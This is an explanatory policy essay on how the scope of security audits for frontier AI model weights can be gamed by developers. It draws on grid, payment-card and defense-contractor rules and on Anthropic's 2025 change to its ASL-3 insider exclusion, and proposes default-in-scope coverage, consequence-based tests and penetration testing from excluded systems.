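Each level's scope depends on what the attackers it covers can do. A developer that claims SL3 has to protect every system that a criminal group or an insider could use to get the weights, whether or not anyone has listed it. The scope widens at higher levels because a state agency can exploit routes that an amateur cannot, such as tampering with hardware before delivery. Developers therefore have a harder time leaving out an inconvenient system, but an auditor would have to judge what each kind of attacker can do, which is much less certain than adding up megawatts.

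RAND also recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. This would reduce both the risk and the number of systems to audit, as genuine segmentation does at a power plant.

RAND's report is advice, so nobody checks compliance with it. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels based on RAND's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security controls for models with "High" capability, and listed regular validation by third-party auditors among them. Each company wrote its own framework and decided when a model had reached a threshold. Neither framework included a list of covered systems that an outsider could check against the company's network.

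### Anthropic's change to the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has publicly changed the scope of its own security standard at least once. At the time, its policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-3 security applied, for example, to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the test for ASL-3 security as a high level of protection against "non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights".

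Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats its security standard had to cover. On May 14, version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic could then meet the standard without being able to stop a sophisticated employee who had no connection to any government.

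In the footnote, Anthropic called insiders "sophisticated" if they had access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase it did not explain. This group could be only the few administrators who can open the files, or everyone who can run an experiment on the training cluster. If a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 20 administer the storage and 600 run experiments, the narrow reading excludes 2% of the staff from the standard and the broad reading excludes 60%.

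CIP-002 gives utilities an incentive to identify fewer systems, because that lowers their obligations. This footnote gave Anthropic the opposite incentive, because counting more systems as processing weights allowed it to exclude more insiders.

In its update log, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" and gives no reason for it. A plausible defense is that the standard was meant for attackers outside government, and an employee who needs the weights for daily work is one of the hardest attackers to stop. A developer might sensibly leave that problem to a higher level. The exclusion also did not mean that Anthropic had no controls on insiders, since its 2024 plans included an insider threat program and a requirement that several people approve access to weights.

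Critics objected mainly to the timing. Anthropic made the change about a week before it announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections, so it appeared to have weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. They also doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees it excluded. Both points are fair, but neither proves that Anthropic would have failed the earlier version.

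The new footnote did not make it any harder for an employee to steal the weights, so the change reduced Anthropic's commitment without reducing the risk. It would count as scope gaming if Anthropic made the change to avoid work that the old wording required, but not if the new wording only described what Anthropic had always intended the standard to cover. The public log does not contain enough information to tell which is true.

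Anthropic is still more open than grid regulators, who do not name the utilities they audit. It published both versions and marked the difference, so outsiders noticed within days. California's law now requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying its framework, but a developer that considered a change minor might conclude that the requirement did not apply.

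### What Anthropic's current policy does

Anthropic replaced this structure in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. It wrote in the accompanying post that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving those safeguards since activating them in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, governance, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from the company's deployed models. It now covers the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only in an appendix of notes. An outsider therefore mainly has to judge whether the Risk Reports account for every important route to the weights, rather than whether Anthropic meets a fixed standard, as before.

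Outsiders have a larger role than before. Anthropic's policy has a section on how external reviewers are chosen and what access they get. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. This gives someone other than management a say in who checks the company's work, although Anthropic still writes the report they review.

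### The boundaries compared

| Text | What it covers | Who decides which systems count | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | "Unreleased model weights", no systems named | Developer | No required audit; attorney general enforces |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | Same words, described "in detail" | Developer, subject to any state rules | No required audit; attorney general enforces |
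| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | Same words as California | Developer | Independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Places that store weights, plus measures on access and insiders | Signatory, within the Code's minimum measures | AI Office, under the AI Act |
| RAND's security levels | Any route open to the chosen class of attacker | Whoever adopts the levels | Nobody |
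| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Weights and "associated systems"; ASL-3 excludes some insiders | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic, with input from outside experts |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risks and goals in its Risk Reports and roadmap | Anthropic | External reviewers of some Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Security levels based on RAND's | Google DeepMind | Mainly its own governance bodies |
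| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Security controls for highly capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI, with third-party security audits |

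## How could an audit of model-weight security prevent its scope from being gamed?

An audit is harder to game when its scope depends on what an attacker could do through each system, and when someone other than the developer checks what the developer left out. The payment-card industry and the US Department of Defense have scoping rules with some of these features. Those rules are a closer match for model weights than CIP-002 because they protect data. Dividing a power plant's controls can limit the damage from an attack, but dividing a developer's servers usually doesn't, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

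### The grid's four routes, applied to AI

Each way utilities have reduced their scope has a counterpart in rules for AI developers, although only one counterpart is documented so far.

| Route | On the grid | AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen lists | Utilities wrote their own tests for critical assets | Developer decides what its security standard covers | Documented |
| Splitting below a threshold | Owner divides the controls of a large plant | Developer divides its servers into groups too small for a size test | Possible |
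| Changing connectivity | Utility puts a converter in front of a relay | Developer puts a service in front of the weights and counts the tools that use it as disconnected | Possible |
| Changing an asset's role | Owner withdraws a blackstart unit | Developer reclassifies a model as released, retired or experimental | Possible |

The documented case is Anthropic's May 2025 change to its own standard, which concerned people rather than systems. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard did not have to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who included both employees with access to the systems that process weights and those who could request temporary access. Anthropic moved its own boundary, though this was not necessarily gaming.

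Splitting is still hypothetical for AI because current rules set no size test for individual systems. State laws do have thresholds for computing power and revenue, but they count affiliates' revenue and later modifications to a model, which blocks two simple ways to split.

If an audit covered only systems with a direct network path to the weights, a research tool that sent its requests through an intermediate service would be out of scope, even if the service carried out every command it received. Utilities and auditors argued over the same issue with relays behind converters.

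When a rule protects only some models, a model's role can determine whether it is covered. A developer that withdraws a model from sale still has the files, and a thief can still run them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error called "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses riskier versions elsewhere. Its examples include internal research models, previews for partners and weights sent to a customer's data center. The paper doesn't name any developer that has used such versions to narrow an audit.

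### Why dividing the servers does not divide the loss

Lost generation adds up in megawatts, so an attacker who takes over half of a segmented plant causes a smaller loss than one who takes over all of it. But if a developer divides its inference servers into two halves, each half still holds at least one complete copy of the model, so an attacker who takes over either half can steal the whole model.

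Division can even increase the risk. Assume again that an attacker has a 0.1 probability of compromising each system, independently of the others. The table shows the probability that the power plant loses at least 1,500 of its 2,000 MW and the probability that the developer loses at least one complete copy of the weights.

| Arrangement | Large loss of generation | Theft of a complete copy |
|---|---|---|
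| One system | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two systems | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Four systems | 0.0037 | 0.34 |

With four systems, the attacker has four chances to steal the same thing:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

The comparison assumes that a small system is as easy to break into as a large one. A developer might protect small systems better, for example by giving fewer people access to each. But that improvement would come from the access controls, not the system's size, so a rule should not put a system in a lower tier just because it is small.

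The exception is a design in which no single system holds a complete copy. Suppose a model is too large for one machine, so eight machines each hold an eighth of it. If a thief had to break into all eight separately, with a 0.1 chance each time, the probability of success would be 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. In practice, the eight machines probably run code from the same deployment system and have the same administrators. An intruder who controls the deployment system or an administrator's account can collect all the parts, which could bring the probability back up to 0.1.

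An auditor should therefore treat the eight machines as one system, along with anything that can bring the parts together. Under NERC's reading of criterion 2.1, owners evaluate each system individually, which would give the wrong answer here. The auditor should also be cautious about incomplete copies, because a thief with seven of the eight parts might be able to train a replacement for the last one. A developer that wants credit for splitting a model should have to show how little the parts are worth separately.

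Splitting an encryption key is more promising. If two services each hold half of the key to a stored checkpoint, and neither can get the other half, a thief has to compromise both:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

This is the same benefit a plant owner gets from two separate control systems. But it protects only stored copies, because inference servers need usable weights in memory.

A thief can also send weights out in pieces over time. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it restricted outbound network traffic to help detect and prevent theft. Suppose a developer limits each system to sending out 10 gigabytes a day. Sending out a one-terabyte model would take 100 days through one system but only five days through 20 systems. An auditor would have to add the limits together, as CIP-002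 adds up the generating capacity of the plants that one control center runs.

### One developer, three possible scopes

A hypothetical AI developer has 40 systems. Three of them, including the main checkpoint archive, store weights. Five more load weights to train, serve or study a model. Another 12, including the login service and the deployment system, can grant access to those eight or change the code that runs on them. The other 20 handle work such as payroll and the public website, and an attacker who controlled them could not affect any of the first 20.

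| What the audit covers | Systems in scope | Share of all systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that store weights | 3 | 7.5% |
| Systems that store or load weights | 3 + 5 = 8 | 20% |
| Systems that could cause the release of weights | 3 + 5 + 12 = 20 | 50% |

All three definitions are plausible, and the same wording can be read as either of the first two. For example, the EU Code's registry covers places where weights "are stored", and people could disagree about whether that includes a copy in a chip's memory.

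Under the narrowest definition, an auditor could test every system in scope and find no faults, but examine only three of the 20 systems that an attacker could use. The developer would get a clean report even though the auditor hadn't tested its login service. The broadest definition covers all 20 systems, so the developer has a good financial reason to prefer the narrowest.

The developer could also reduce its scope by changing the systems. If it loaded weights on two systems instead of five, and removed seven of the 12 systems' power over the rest, the broadest definition would cover ten systems:

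3 + 2 + 5 = 10

An attacker would then have half as many systems to try. If the developer instead persuaded the auditor to switch from the broadest definition to the middle one, the scope would fall further, from 20 systems to eight, but the attacker would have as many systems to try as before.

### How payment-card and defense rules draw the boundary

Companies that handle card payments follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, explains how to apply it in *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017). US defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information come under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) explains what is in scope for the second of CMMC's three levels.

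| Question | PCI DSS | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Are systems that hold the data in scope? | Yes, with everything on the same part of the network | Yes |
| Are systems that protect them in scope? | Yes | Yes, for the requirements relevant to their function |
| What about systems that could hold the data but are not meant to? | In scope if they can reach systems that hold it | In scope, but assessors usually only review documents |
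| What must the company show to exclude a system? | That an attacker with full control of it could not affect the data's security | That it cannot hold the data, protects nothing that does, and is separate |
| Who checks the boundary? | The assessor | The contractor itself or an outside assessor, depending on the type of assessment |

Both sets of rules cover more than the systems that hold the data. For the hypothetical developer, both would cover the login service, which the narrowest definition leaves out.

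CMMC and the PCI Council's guidance differ over computers used to control other computers remotely. CMMC excludes a computer from scope if it only displays a remote desktop and sends it keystrokes and mouse movements, because the protected information stays on the remote machine. In one of the PCI Council's examples, an administrator's computer stays fully in scope even though it can reach the card systems only through a guarded intermediate machine. The PCI approach is safer for model weights because an intruder who takes over an administrator's computer can send the remote machine commands, including ones that copy the weights elsewhere.

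Card data is an imperfect analogy for model weights because dividing it reduces the loss from a single theft, as division does at a power plant. A company that splits ten million card numbers evenly among ten isolated databases limits a single theft to one million. An AI auditor could borrow PCI's rules about connected systems, but should not assume that a smaller environment holds less valuable data.

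### Should every system be in scope by default?

The PCI Council recommends starting from the assumption that "everything is in scope until verified otherwise". In 2009, Assante asked utilities to take the same approach. Honest companies also need this approach. In a press release, *Guidance Clarifies Scoping Principles Outlined in the PCI Data Security Standard* (2016), the Council said that breach investigations kept finding companies that did not know the compromised systems held card data. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a researcher copied a checkpoint for an experiment and forgot about it.

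The main drawback is the work of writing and checking a reason for every exclusion. The hypothetical developer would need 20 reasons, but a real one may have thousands of laptops and internal services. Entergy raised the same objection with FERC in 2008. A developer could reduce the work by justifying the exclusion of whole networks at once, for example by showing that nothing on the office network can reach the weights or the systems that protect them.

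Excluding equipment takes less work under CMMC. A contractor must be ready to justify exclusions, but the Department of Defense requires no documentation for out-of-scope equipment. An assessor who receives no list of excluded systems will have trouble telling a deliberate exclusion from an oversight. In an audit of model-weight security, a short written reason for each excluded network seems worth the effort.

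Companies may also resist default coverage so strongly that the regulator abandons it. *Cybersecurity Regulation* (Dempsey, 2022) describes how this happened with US oil and gas pipelines. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators to reset all their passwords by fixed dates and install every software patch within 30 days. Operators said this was impossible. A year later, the agency limited those rules to "critical cyber systems", meaning any that could disrupt operations if compromised. The new rules did not specifically require an inventory, so an inspector might have no full list to check an operator's choice of critical systems against.

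The pipeline agency's first order covered a broad set of systems and applied the same controls to all of them. An AI audit could avoid this by requiring the developer to account for every system without applying every control to each one. PCI and CMMC both separate the question of which systems are in scope from the question of which controls apply to them. CMMC, for example, assesses a security tool only against the requirements relevant to what the tool does.

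### Covering anything that could release the weights

Even if an audit covers every system by default, it needs a test for what the developer may exclude. The best candidate is whether an attacker who controlled the system could cause the release of the weights. The revised pipeline rules also define scope by consequence, and *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) argues that industrial companies should divide their systems by physical consequence rather than by network connection. A test based on consequences would make it harder for a developer to exclude a system by putting an intermediate service in front of the weights or by calling a model experimental.

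In PCI's version of the test, the assessor assumes that an attacker has administrator access to a system and asks whether the attacker could then affect the security of the card data. Applied to model weights, this test would put the hypothetical developer's deployment system in scope and leave out a public website on a separate network.

But the chain has no obvious end. A tool that manages employees' laptops might be able to install software on the laptop of an engineer who approves code changes. If so, the tool could help an attacker release the weights, and so could whatever controls the tool. If applied strictly, the test might put most of a company's systems in scope, and auditors would spend much of their time on systems that matter very little.

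A developer could break the chain with a barrier that still works if one side is compromised. For example, it could require a second engineer to approve each code change from a separately managed device. An attacker who took over the laptop tool could not change the code. If the auditor confirmed this, the developer could exclude the tool from scope. PCI allows similar exclusions if controls give "reasonable assurance" that the excluded system cannot be used to compromise an in-scope system.

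Whoever designs the audit must also choose whether it should consider what a system can do or only what the developer intends it to do. CMMC Level 2 is lenient with equipment that could hold protected information but is not meant to. Assessors review the contractor's documents, and if these raise questions, any extra check must not materially increase the cost of the assessment. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) that this category could reduce what assessors examine. At Level 3, the Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Scope* treats the same equipment as if it held the information.

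The Level 3 approach is better for model weights because a research tool that can open weight files is useful to a thief, whatever the company's policy on using it. This approach costs more, but the developer can avoid the extra cost by removing the tool's access.

### Who should approve the boundary?

PCI comes closer than CIP-002 to the outside review that FERC wanted in 2008. The company defines its scope, and the assessor must confirm that the scope is accurate and properly documented before relying on it.

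A lawsuit over defense research at Georgia Tech shows what can go wrong when nobody checks the scope first. The Department of Justice alleged that a cybersecurity lab there worked on defense contracts for years without a required security plan, and that the plan it adopted in 2020 left out some of the laptops, desktops and servers it should have covered. Later that year, Georgia Tech gave the Department of Defense a security score of 98 for its whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single IT system to score, and that the score was for a "fictitious" environment.

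Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle with the Department of Justice without admitting liability, so the allegations remain unproven. Georgia Tech had argued that the security rules did not apply to its contracts, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K*. If the government was right, this was a serious case of scope gaming, because the high score was for an invented environment and did nothing to protect real systems. Two whistleblowers brought the suit, which suggests that an AI audit should also give employees a safe way to report systems missing from its scope.

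Some evidence suggests that outside checks change results. Jablonski and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which 69% of defense contractors claimed to comply with the relevant security standard, but only 30% passed verified assessments. The figures cover compliance in general, so they don't show how many contractors had drawn the wrong boundary.

An auditor would need some information that does not come from the developer's list. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company uses its computing hardware, partly because gaps in the records may point to activity the auditors don't know about. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, but the systems on its list account for only 92,000. The auditor can ask what the other 8,000 are doing and whether they hold weights. This method would not find a login service left off the list, because such a service needs few chips, so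 the auditor would also have to trace who can grant access.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with more freedom for auditors at the deeper levels. A level 1 audit typically lasts a few weeks, concentrates on a particular AI system and relies heavily on what the company provides, so it could easily miss a badly drawn scope boundary. Level 2 takes months and looks at the company more broadly. Level 3 takes several years and is the first level at which auditors can examine any area of concern. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider level 3 not yet feasible. But auditors don't need a multiyear engagement to reject a list that omits the login service, and a regulator could give them that power from the start.

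Two objections to FERC's 2008 plan, about confidentiality and the reviewer's conflict of interest, also apply to outside approval. To protect confidentiality, reviewers could read the list on the developer's premises. The conflict would be smaller if one firm approved the boundary and another did the audit, but then more people would see the list.

A developer that pays for its own audit could also look for an auditor who accepts a short list of what is in scope. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to prevent this, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay for audits.

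### Attack tests that start outside the boundary

A written reason for excluding a system is a prediction that an attacker could not use it to reach the weights. Testers can check this by trying to reach the weights from that system. PCI requires companies that reduce their scope through segmentation to have the separation tested this way at least once a year. Since February 2018, service providers have had to do so every six months.

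The test has to start from an excluded system because real attackers often do. In *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, Troy Leach of the PCI Security Standards Council explained that attackers often target out-of-scope systems because these have fewer controls, then use them to reach the card data. Testers who attack only the listed systems miss the places where security is likely to be weakest.

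For an AI developer, testers could start with an ordinary employee's account, or with control of a server excluded from the audit's scope, and try to copy a dummy file stored under the same protection as the weights. If they succeeded, the auditor would have direct evidence that the scope boundary was wrong, even if the developer's diagrams supported it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic already expected "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by expert attackers, but did not say where the tests should start.

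A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose one of the invented developer's 20 excluded systems has a hidden route to the weights. If testers try five of the 20 at random, they have only a 25% chance of including that system, and they could still miss the route. Results also depend on the testers' skill and time. Defenses that stop a criminal group may not stop a state agency, so the audit report should specify the kind of attacker the testers imitated.

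Skilled testers are expensive, and careless ones could interrupt a training run or damage live systems. Testers also learn how to steal the weights, or at least how to get part of the way. Even so, testing is probably the best value among these remedies because it doesn't depend on the developer's list being honest or complete.

### What should trigger a new review?

A correct boundary can become wrong as soon as the developer opens a new data center. CMMC requires a new assessment after significant changes to a network's design or boundary, such as an expansion or a merger. If a contractor only adds or removes equipment inside the existing boundary, its yearly statement that it still complies is enough. PCI calls for companies to confirm their scope at least once a year and before each assessment.

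A yearly check would be slow for an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For weight security, the triggers could include:

- a new place that stores or loads weights
- a new cloud company or customer with its own copy
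- a new tool or group of staff with access to the weights
- a change to the login, encryption-key or code-deployment systems

If every change triggered a new audit, a fast-growing developer would never finish being audited. Some developers might also delay useful changes, such as moving weights to safer storage, to avoid a review. CMMC's exception for routine changes reduces this problem. For example, an auditor would learn little by starting again after a developer added 500 identical servers to an approved cluster. But developers could dispute which changes are "significant", so a fixed list of triggers would be harder to game.

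The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) acknowledges that newer network designs complicate both determining scope and keeping networks separate. Automatic monitoring could alert the auditor when a system gains access to the weights, but it would add another powerful system to protect and would miss routes nobody had thought to monitor.

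### The case for a narrow scope

Some of the safest designs have the fewest systems in scope. The PCI Council recommends keeping card data in fewer, better controlled places because this reduces the cost of an assessment and the risk to the company. CMMC lets contractors isolate protected information in a separate part of their network so they don't have to secure everything else to the same standard. RAND gave AI developers similar advice about their weights.

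A small environment is also easier to audit well. An auditor with 200 working days and 20 systems can spend ten days on each. After the hypothetical developer cuts its scope to ten systems, the auditor can spend 20 days on each, enough to look at the code and access records instead of relying on interviews. In a smaller environment, fewer administrators need access and unusual activity is easier to notice.

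Reserving the strictest controls for the systems that matter most also gives security staff more time to protect them, as NERC's low-impact tier does for utilities. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 standard to require about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

Isolation slows research because staff have to work through restricted tools and wait for approvals. A developer under pressure to release a model may gradually add exceptions until the environment is no longer isolated. The PCI Council also warns that segmentation is "not a silver bullet" and advises companies to secure out-of-scope systems too.

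An audit could reward a developer for confining its model weights to a small environment without letting it shrink the scope by redefining what counts. The developer would start with everything in scope. It could remove a network once testers with administrator access to that network had tried and failed to reach the weights or anything that protects them. If a later test succeeded, the network would come back into scope until the developer had closed the route the testers used.
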